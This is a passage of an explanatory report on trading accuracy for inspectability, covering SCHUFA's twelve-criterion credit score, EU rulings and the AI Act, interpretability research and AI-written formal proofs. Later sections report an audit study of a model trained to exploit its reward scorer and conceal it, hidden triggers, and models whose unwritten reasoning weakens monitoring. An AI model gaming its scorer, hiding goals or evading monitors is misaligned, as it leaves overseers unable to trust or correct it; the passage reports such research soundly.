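| Instalment loan record | 0 to 19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0 to 55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | | **700** |

SCHUFA also sorts scores into classes. According to Expatica, a guide for foreigners, "good" starts at 709 points and "excellent" at 776. The tenant is nine points short of "good". Without the application for a second account, the score would be 735. If the tenant had also spent ten years at the same address, it would be 798.

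People can also use the table to plan. For example, getting a first credit card to build up a credit history can lower a person's score, because SCHUFA gives 24 points for having no card, none for a first card in its first six months, and only 23 once the card is a year old. Applying for the card can take off another 35 points for a year. Someone who has never borrowed and has no card can still reach 877 points, well inside the top class.

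Outsiders can also check some of SCHUFA's statements. SCHUFA reports that it has cut the weight of enquiries from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. In the new score, the two criteria for enquiries add up to 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6%.

SCHUFA exaggerates slightly when it calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score. A debt collector's inquiry lowers a person's score for 12 months, but SCHUFA doesn't say by how many points in its description of the payment criterion. People with an unpaid default get no score, and SCHUFA instead reports the default to the company requesting the score. The points also don't show how likely SCHUFA thinks a default is, because it dropped the old percentages for clarity.

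### How much accuracy did SCHUFA give up?

Nobody appears to have published figures showing whether the new score predicts as well as the old one. SCHUFA says that the new score predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this, but an outsider would need the AUC of both scores on the same recent borrowers to compare them.

SCHUFA's account before the launch suggests that making the score easier to explain did reduce its accuracy. The old scores dated from 2016 and relied on data from 2014. Andre Muhle, who heads SCHUFA's department for decision strategies, said that newer data alone would have improved the predictions significantly. SCHUFA then removed interactions and factors that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, which cancelled out that gain.

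So the new score can be as accurate as its predecessor and still carry a capability penalty. In an invented example, fresh data would have raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80, but simplifying the model brought it back to 0.78. SCHUFA could truthfully report that accuracy hadn't changed, even though the penalty was 0.02. The penalty might be larger, because SCHUFA ruled out complex AI models, one of which might have exceeded 0.80. On other credit data, though, inspectable models have lost little or no accuracy compared with complex ones.

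Some of the lost accuracy may come from SCHUFA now giving every industry the same score, rather than from making the score readable. A phone company and a mortgage bank, for example, face different risks. SCHUFA could have published six short scorecards, one for each industry, and kept some of that accuracy, but consumers would then have had six scores to follow.

SCHUFA has released one set of figures about the change, which Huertas quotes. Under the new score, 83% of people stay in the same class, 9% move up and 8% move down. These figures measure how far the two scores agree, not which is right more often. Banks may have better evidence, since some could be running both scores side by side during the transition.

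Fewer inputs also mean fewer chances for the typing errors Rudin warned about. If each entry had a 1% chance of being wrong, 11% of people would have at least one error among twelve entries, compared with 92% among 250, though many of the 250 probably had little effect on the score.

### What lenders can add back

A bank doesn't have to rely on the twelve criteria. Jäger notes that banks often have their own standards and check income and spending. SCHUFA also supplies information from its files with the score, so a bank could look there for some of the patterns that SCHUFA left out. BBVA already uses the score, and its *The new SCHUFA score* describes how the bank also considers information on fraud and credit history. Huertas advises firms to check whether they now need extra data or models of their own.

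Suppose 6% of applicants with a score of 700 default. The bank can see that a quarter of them regularly overdraw their accounts. In that group 15% default, compared with 3% of the others. If the bank refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%, it would lend to all of these applicants based on the score alone, but would refuse those who overdraw if it also used its own data.

A bank that combines the SCHUFA score with hundreds of other inputs in an ensemble of trees recovers accuracy, perhaps more than SCHUFA gave up, but its decision is opaque even though anyone can recalculate the score. A refused applicant won't find the reason in SCHUFA's table. An online shop has much less data to add about a new customer, so any loss of accuracy probably affects companies like that most.

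A study reported by the science news service idw found that a record of a missed payment influences credit decisions more strongly than the score does. Lenders may therefore still refuse a consumer with a respectable score because of a single missed payment.

### Two rulings from the EU's highest court

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they seriously affect someone. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract makes it necessary, a specific law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. A credit bureau could once argue that these limits didn't apply to it because it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

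On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, that calculating a score itself counts as an automated decision if a company relies heavily on that score. People affected can ask for a human review, give their side, contest the result, and get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A company can avoid some of this by giving the score less influence or having an employee decide. A few of SCHUFA's customers changed their procedures after the ruling, according to heise online. Having an employee decide could protect applicants if the employee really considers each case, but the clinicians who followed a biased model's advice show that a person's involvement may not be enough.

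The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after using an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for her score, the bureau sent one that showed excellent creditworthiness (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025, *Explaining credit scores*). She went to court to find out how the bureau had arrived at the assessment the phone company used.

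An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the bureau to disclose how it had turned the customer's data into inputs, the value of each input, and exactly how the model converted them into a score. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union required an explanation that was easier to understand. According to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is sufficient. The court suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result.

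For the tenant above, such an explanation could be that the score would have been 735 without the application for a second account. American refusal letters don't have to include this much. But a company with an opaque model can produce the same kind of explanation by changing an input and running the model again. The ruling therefore requires companies to give reasons, but it doesn't protect inspectable models from opaque competitors.

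Langenbucher and Bauer see a danger in letting companies explain themselves this way. A company could pick, from the many possible changes to an applicant's data, those that make its model look sensible, and outsiders couldn't tell without access to the model. The two also regret that the court rejected the formula as an explanation, since experts could have used it to audit the score on consumers' behalf. They propose that a neutral body examine the model and write standardised explanations.

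A public points table mostly solves this problem, because anyone can calculate how a change would affect the score and catch a misleading example. The company can still keep its cut-off and any other data it uses secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### What the law required and what SCHUFA chose

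Blasek (2025) notes that SCHUFA dates the start of its transparency campaign to 2022, before either ruling. But SCHUFA was already under legal pressure by then, as the first case (C-634/21) had reached the court in 2021. Huertas reports that SCHUFA describes its reforms as voluntary, while commentators think the rulings made more transparency unavoidable. Both views can be right, because the law required only part of what SCHUFA did.

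The law required an explanation that the person concerned could understand, at least where the score was decisive. It also limited how long SCHUFA could keep some data. SCHUFA had stored insolvency records for up to three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. The court found that SCHUFA couldn't justify this without weighing the harm to the people concerned, and SCHUFA now deletes the records after six months.

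No ruling required SCHUFA to use only twelve criteria, give every industry the same score, remove interactions or adopt a table of points that anyone can read. It could have kept its 250 attributes and tried to explain each person's result accurately. No certifier was asking to inspect the model either. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, doesn't monitor how credit bureaus calculate scores, according to its *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019). However, banks need supervisory approval before they switch to the new score.

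SCHUFA had first tried to explain the complicated scores. It put a simulator online to show people how, for example, a new contract would affect them, but too often the effect depended on the individual case. Birkholz conceded that the simulator couldn't be completely satisfactory. SCHUFA then simplified the score until the explanations worked. Pressure to give reasons did lead the company to an inspectable model, but only because it found the old one too difficult to explain. A company with better explanation software might have kept the old model.

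Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which applies from November 2026, is Germany's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by the country's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). The section sets requirements for transparency, comprehensibility and the use of data. Individuals still enforce their rights under the GDPR.

An earlier draft of section 37a lapsed at the end of a parliamentary term. According to Blasek's conference slides, it would have required bureaus to explain in plain language, among other things, the data used, the weight of the most influential criteria, how much the score reveals, and who received it. SCHUFA's table gives the weights directly. A bureau with an ensemble of trees would have had to estimate them, which the draft did not rule out. vzbv's *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich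 verankern* pointed out that the draft could apply only where a score was decisive.

### Complaints about a formula anyone can read

vzbv's June 2026 review covered cases that people had brought to consumer advice centres between March and May. Advisers recorded them because they were particularly striking, so the review can't establish how common the problems are, but it does show what can still confuse or anger people when the points are public.

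Several people had dropped a class although nothing in their finances had changed. One complained that their score had risen under the old system, then fallen sharply a day later under the new one. Explaining such a fall would require the old formula as well as the points table. If SCHUFA's figure of 8% applies to everyone on file, more than five million people moved down a class. Some who asked why received only general information about the method, and one man who wrote in early April had received no reply by the beginning of May.

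In other cases, the table explains the result, but people reject the explanation. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt harmed by his score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings or income, and he gets no points for the mortgage criterion. Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA says people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties.

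That may well be true, but consumers can't confirm it from the table. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, they can see which way a factor counts but not why, or whether it would still count if the model included something better, such as income. SCHUFA would have to publish evidence from its data to settle the question. At least the man and the tenant know what they are objecting to, which was impossible when the score used 250 attributes and a secret formula.

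A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of youth as risks. Age isn't one of the criteria, but full points for credit card history require having had a card for 15 years, which no 22-year-old has. SCHUFA replies that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the "good" or "excellent" class. This doesn't refute the complaint, because a young person can have a good score and still lose points for being young.

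Some disputes are about the data. One person wanted to correct the date of their move, which can be worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA would accept only an official certificate that the person had to pay for, and didn't say where the wrong date had come from. Mistakes about defaults can do more damage. A paid-off default recorded by mistake would take 164 points off the tenant's score, and an unpaid one would leave the tenant with no score. In the study reported by idw, SCHUFA said that 31% of individual concerns in 2023 were about negative entries, and that 15% of those complaints were justified.

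People also told advisers that they felt forced to plan their lives around the score, for instance by not switching to a cheaper provider. The table can dispel some of these fears. Changing electricity supplier doesn't lower the score if the resulting credit check is the only one outside banking that year. Opening a new bank account does take points off, and closing the old one might take off more if SCHUFA stops counting its age.

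SCHUFA wanted people to be able to influence their scores, so some of this is intended. But it could also make the score less accurate over time. If many people begin keeping unused credit cards just to raise their scores, a card's age will become a weaker predictor of whether its owner pays on time.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU AI Act will add duties for AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk unless they are used to detect fraud. Article 13 requires the maker to design the system so that the company using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, a person must be able to oversee the system, understand what it can and can't do, watch for over-reliance, and override or stop it. The maker must also document the system and test its accuracy.

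Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output have a right to an explanation. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It could matter most when an employee makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply then.

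A company can meet all of these duties even if nobody can read its model in full. The duties combine a reasons requirement with an evidence requirement, and they are much closer to European aviation's approach than to a ban on opaque models. It isn't clear that the Act covers scorecards. The Act isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people, but SCHUFA's points came from a statistical fit to past data. If scorecards did fall outside the Act, their makers would avoid a good deal of paperwork and so have an incentive to choose them.

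These rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley, the dates moved mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

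Systems on the market before the new requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A lender that introduces an opaque scoring model before December 2027 could therefore keep using it for years, though it would still have to give refused applicants the explanations that the GDPR requires.

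## Frontier models: the cost of making them inspectable, and their use in writing inspectable systems

SCHUFA made its score readable by cutting its criteria from about 250 to twelve. Nobody can simplify a language model that way, because its input is whatever text a user types and its rule consists of billions of weights. Developers can try to train a readable language model from the start, or study an ordinary one after training. They can also have an opaque model write something people can read, such as a scorecard or a program.

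### A language model with almost no connections

In a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, most internal units connect to many others. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and an idea may involve many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections.

The OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread an idea over many units.

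To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest part of the network, known as a circuit, that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. The program froze the other units at their average activity so that they carried no information about the specific input. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

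One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and a non-specialist could follow it. Early in the network, one unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information from one position in the text to another) uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The model then writes the matching mark.

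Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A programmer would count the open brackets, but the model takes an average over the text so far. In simplified form, it calculates

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{open brackets}}{\text{symbols so far}}$$

and writes two closing brackets if the signal is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten symbols, a simple list has a signal of 1/10, or 0.10, and a list inside a list has 2/10, or 0.20, so the model gets both right. But after 20 symbols the list inside a list also has a signal of 0.10, and the model leaves out a bracket.

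Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the model made it. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the first mistake in ordinary models of similar ability too. This is a stronger result than the asthma case because the researchers used a readable model to predict a specific fault and then confirmed it in models that nobody could read.

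However, the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, and chose ones that looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. A certifier who read only the circuits wouldn't know what the other connections do on other text. The sparse models are much easier to study than ordinary ones, but nobody has yet read the complete decision rule of one.

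A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), starts with single weights instead of tasks, since the same weight can take part in many circuits. It reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, but even ten million would take a person about 80 working years at one minute each. An AI system could explain the weights instead, but then the certifier would have to trust its explanations.

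### A hundred to a thousand times the computing bill

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train and one cent per answer, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion to train and $1 to $10 per answer.

Better training methods and software could reduce this inefficiency. For example, many units in the sparse models end up doing nothing. But the researchers attribute much of the inefficiency to fundamental constraints and don't expect such networks ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They rule out training a readable frontier model with this method, but hope for a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Even if they succeeded today, the best readable language model would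 be about six years behind the frontier, a much larger loss than the one or two hundredths of AUC at stake in a typical credit model.

A sparse model becomes both more capable and more readable if the network grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, so that each unit has fewer connections. However, developers have limited computing power to grow the network, and a competitor could spend the same money on an ordinary model that is far more capable.

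Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker on a second task. The ordinary model keeps its efficiency, but the sparse model is only a stand-in for it, so Rudin's objection to unfaithful stand-ins applies.

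### Naming the concepts in one layer

A concept bottleneck is a less drastic design. The developer adds a layer in which each unit represents a named concept, such as "complaint about the price", and the model must pass information through this layer before producing an output. An expert can adjust the model by changing those concepts, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.

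*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) found that concept bottleneck models matched ordinary language models at classifying text, and sometimes beat them. Classification is a favourable test because a short list of concepts is enough to tell a sports report from a business report. To generate text, the researchers had to add a second set of units that were not tied to named concepts.

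The start-up Guide Labs released a larger version, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It has eight billion parameters and makes its predictions largely through concepts, some labelled by people and others formed by the model during training. The company estimates that the model reaches about 90% of the capability of existing models while using less training data. The loss on difficult reasoning could be much larger than this average suggests, but the overall loss is clearly far smaller than for sparse models.

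The reader also gets much less. The effect of each concept is visible but the calculation behind it isn't, as with the external risk estimate on the FICO scorecard. A reader can see that "medical advice" influenced a sentence, but not how the network determined that the text it was processing was about medical advice. This could help a company give reasons for an output, as long as the unnamed units didn't contribute much, but it wouldn't satisfy an inspection requirement.

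### Can a certifier use what researchers learn after training?

The most capable models are neither sparse nor built around named concepts, so a certifier would have to rely on what researchers can learn about them after they are built. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

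Hilton was responding to a 26,000-word blog post by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, who thinks that neural networks may be far easier to understand than they look. One of his examples is a unit in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats for no apparent reason. He argues that it detects a V shape found in both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Even if Cammarata is right about frontier models, someone would still have to interpret them.

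Two of the leading research teams no longer make fully explaining how models work their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, which Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour during training and finding its cause.

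Part of Lindsey's reasoning raises a concern about certifying frontier models by evidence alone. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Certifiers who relied on written reasoning would learn less from each new generation, so looking inside the model becomes more valuable, even if it gives only a partial view.

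The amount of material to inspect is itself a problem. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) into features that people can try to name. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2026), and many of them concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. If 100 features were active at each of 2,000 tokens, a reader would have 200,000 activations to review.

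In preliminary work, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the model's activity over a whole turn before extracting features, which would cut those 200,000 items to about 100 for a single long turn. In one example, an assistant asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 answers 95, when the right answer is 88. The strongest features from the usual method concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature after averaging concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

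An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the usual ones. The averaged description is shorter and easier to read because it leaves out detail, and an auditor can't tell in advance whether that detail matters.

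Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, which a certifier could read without any training in neural networks. But the text is still a post-hoc explanation, and the translator is as opaque as the model it describes. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate methods that monitor a model's internal activity, which suggests that a certifier shouldn't rely on them yet.

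### What would count as evidence

An explanation method needs a known error rate to be used for certification. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability research lacks agreed standards of success and should be judged by whether its findings lead to better decisions about a model. Many studies look at small models predicting a single token, which may reveal little about a large model writing a long answer. On one benchmark for steering language models, plain instructions or further training often worked better than methods based on the model's internals.

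Access is another obstacle, because most methods require a model's weights and the companies with the most capable models usually keep those secret. A regulator could demand the weights, or a developer could show them to the regulator in confidence, much as the FDA has suggested for information about foundation models. Outside researchers still could not check the regulator's conclusions.

One way to measure error rates is to plant a fault and see who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. Three found it, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversation with the model. The fourth, which could only converse with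 the model, did not. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. They also knew there was a fault to find, which a certifier usually doesn't know.

Orgad and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to achieve without interpretability, because tests alone can't rule out a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They are right about the tests, but interpretability can't currently rule out such a trigger either. Finding a fault inside a model is a good reason to refuse approval, but finding none is only a weak reason to grant it.

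The methods could be more useful for narrower questions. In finance, for example, *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) discusses using them to identify and locate changes in a language model's computations. A bank that had already tested one version of a model might find it useful to know what an update had altered, even without a complete account of the model.

### Having an opaque model write a readable one

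A certifier could inspect only what a frontier model produces, just as certifiers approve software without examining the programmer's brain. A scorecard is equally easy to check whether a person, a search program or a chatbot wrote it.

Engineers and scientists already use opaque models to find short equations. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) describe symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple formula that fits a dataset or the output of a larger model. In one version, the researcher supplies a library of possible terms, and the program keeps only the few needed for the fit.

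The input can even be a video of a swinging pendulum. A neural network compresses each image into two numbers, which correspond to the pendulum's angle $\theta$ and how fast the angle is changing. The search program then looks for an equation that describes how those numbers change. For an ideal pendulum of length $L$, it should find

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. An engineer can compare this with a textbook. But if the finished product has to work from video, it still needs the network that turns pixels into an angle, and that part is opaque. A machine with an angle sensor could use the equation alone.

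Vinuesa and colleagues accept that a simple equation may describe the data less accurately, in return for a mechanism that holds more generally. A frontier model can't eliminate that loss of accuracy, because a short rule has the same limits whoever writes it. It could reduce the loss caused by poor design by suggesting better inputs, or by checking each line against the literature, as the GPT-6 agent did with the kidney rules.

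Using frontier models to write inspectable systems could also reduce the loss of generality. Building a separate inspectable model for each job is expensive if each takes a team of analysts several months, but much less so if a frontier model can draft one in an afternoon. A lender would still have no inspectable model for jobs that need a frontier model's command of language, such as answering an applicant's letter.

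### 180 million lines of proof

Conventional code can do more than a scorecard, but people often miss mistakes when they read a long program. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement about the program, such as "no input makes it crash", and then a proof of that statement that a small, trusted program can check. This used to take years of expert work, as it did for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code.

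In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a much larger experiment. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the procedure.

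The team started with these libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and reports any that make it crash. Software turned each test into a formal statement that the program won't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Running the test could never establish this, since even a ten-byte input has more than a septillion possible values. The statement covered the compiled program, which is the instructions the processor carries out, rather than the source code a programmer writes.

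Claude then had to prove each statement in Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If a program has a bug of the relevant kind, the statement is false and cannot be proved, so the attempt can lead to the bug. Claude found hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared corrections for them. One, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs write past the end of their allotted memory, a common way for attackers to break into a computer. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published specification.

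The proofs total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take almost six years, but nobody has to read them. A certifier needs to read the statement, accept the formal description of the processor, and trust the checker. It doesn't matter that an opaque model wrote the proof, because the checker would reject a faulty one.

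A proof like this is about the strongest possible evidence under an evidence requirement. It also leaves less for a person to inspect, because the certifier checks whether a statement of what the program should do is right instead of reading the whole program.

### When the proof is correct and the program is wrong

If an AI system writes the FICO scorecard as a program and types 73% instead of 37% in the line for credit use, a proof that the program never crashes would still succeed. Trying to prove that the program always awards the points in the published table would expose the error. But neither proof would reveal a mistake in the table itself, and the lender needs data to establish that the score predicts defaults, because no theorem about the code can do so.

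Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, divide the problem into two parts. They work for Runtime Verification, which does formal verification for clients, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still necessary, but their examples are convincing.

The first problem is that a proof may be about a description of the program instead of the program. When researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially the model from the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. On the same benchmark, formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

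The second is that the formal statement may not express what anyone intended. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark that contains deliberate errors. A student concludes from $3^x = 5$ that $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. An AI system translated the student's claim into formal language and specified that $x$ was a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would accept it, and a reader who trusted the checker would not learn that the proof depended on an impossible assumption.

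Mistakes like these are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics that the computer accepted 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. People get specifications wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified code. In 80 of its 161 problems, they found arguable errors in the reference specifications used to judge answers. The agents were good at finding these errors, which suggests that AI audits could help correct specifications.

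The experiment with 123 libraries largely avoids both problems. Claude proved its theorems about the compiled code, so the only separate description that could be inaccurate was that of the processor. The statements to be proved came from existing tests, so Claude could not make its task easier by weakening them. However, most of the theorems show only that a program never crashes, and such a program can still give wrong answers.

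A regulated company could combine these methods by having a frontier model write a lending program, having people write the requirements, and proving that the program meets them. Useful requirements might be that an additional missed payment never lowers the predicted risk, or that race is never an input. These rules are short enough for a regulator to read and argue about. The proofs would cover only the properties people thought to write down, as with the small aviation networks that Reluplex checked.

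### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which a computer can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability:

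$$P(\text{outcome is acceptable} \mid \text{AI's actions},\ \text{world model}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest risk that society is willing to accept.

In a hypothetical insulin pump, an opaque model chooses the dose. The specification is that the patient's blood glucose never falls below 4 units, and the world model is a set of equations for how insulin changes blood glucose. Before each dose, the verifier tries to prove that the dose is safe. If it can't, the pump falls back on a cautious fixed rule. A certifier would have to read the equations and the specification but not the model that chooses the doses.

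The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model's equations are. Suppose the patient's glucose is 12 and the model assumes that each dose unit lowers it by exactly 3. The verifier will allow up to 2.7 units. But patients differ, so a careful designer would assume a drop of 2 to 4 per unit and require a proof for the whole range, which reduces the limit to 2 units. A typical patient, whose glucose does fall by 3 per unit, then ends up at 6 instead of about 4, which is safe but less tightly controlled. The uncertainty has created a capability penalty, even though the AI that chooses the doses is as opaque and capable as before.

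If an unusual patient's glucose drops by 5 per dose unit, the same 2 dose units lower it to a dangerous 2. The proof is still correct because it didn't cover that patient. It also wouldn't cover someone who had been drinking if the designer had left alcohol out of the equations. Designers can add the factors they know about, and the pump can stop when its readings differ from the model's predictions, but by then the insulin may already be in the patient's body.

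Insulin is also a fairly easy case, since doctors have studied its effects for a century. Nobody has equations for how a chatbot's advice will affect the person who reads it, or a definition of harm precise enough to use in a proof. Supporters of the approach expect AI to help write the world models, because people couldn't write enough of them by hand. People would then have to review those models, and the errors in CLEVER suggest that even short specifications are hard to get right.

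Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build the necessary tools. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under Dalrymple with a budget of £59 million, aims to produce a "gatekeeper" that checks what other AI systems may do. The programme is still open for funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification and on category theory, a branch of mathematics that can help researchers combine separate models into larger ones. Other teams work on what ARIA calls sociotechnical integration, which includes questions that mathematics can't settle, such as who decides how much risk is acceptable and who writes the specification.

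## Whether regulated demand can keep inspectable designs alive

ARIA is spending public money on verification tools that few companies would pay for yet. Inspectable designs would have a more secure future if customers paid for them, and regulated industries are the most likely customers. Whether their demand is enough depends on whether it has to sustain the inspectable products now in use, the research that improves them, or a readable alternative to frontier models. These need very different amounts of money.

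To stay in use, a model needs customers who keep renewing and a supplier who can refit it when the data change. Scorecards meet both needs easily. Lenders have bought them since the late 1950s, a single analyst can refit one, and thousands of German companies have already switched to SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score.

Research on inspectable models needs customers who will pay more for better ones. A rule that forces banks to buy inspectable models doesn't guarantee such customers. If supervisors accept every inspectable model on the market, a supplier can keep selling a decade-old one. But lenders compete on accuracy, so some would pay for an improvement. The research is also cheap by AI standards. Liu and colleagues' scorecard program runs on a laptop, so most of the cost is salaries.

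An interpretable alternative to frontier models would be far more expensive, because OpenAI's sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulated industries spend $20 billion a year on AI and their suppliers put 5% of it into training an interpretable general-purpose model. That $1 billion would achieve about as much as $1 million to $10 million spent on an ordinary model. Regulated buyers also have little legal reason to want such a model. American guidance on model risk in banks, for example, excludes generative AI. Their demand is therefore very unlikely to produce a rival to frontier models, but it might still support products and research.

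### When a buyer should choose the inspectable model

A buyer who looks only at costs and benefits should choose the inspectable model if

$$A + I > \Delta \times s \times n$$

$A$ is the yearly value of legal access, or what the buyer gains because the law makes the inspectable model easier to use. $I$ is the yearly value of finding errors by inspecting the model. On the other side, $\Delta$ is the capability penalty in extra mistakes per decision, $s$ is the cost of each mistake (the stakes), and $n$ is the number of decisions a year.

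All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Small lender | Hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 20,000 loan applications | 50,000 patients going home |
| Extra mistakes with the inspectable model | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of each extra mistake | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| **Total cost of the penalty** | **$90,000** | **$600,000** |
| Legal access | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Errors found by inspection | $40,000 | $720,000 |
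| **Total benefit of the inspectable model** | **$100,000** | **$870,000** |
| Extra mistakes at which the two sides are equal | 11.1 | 58 |

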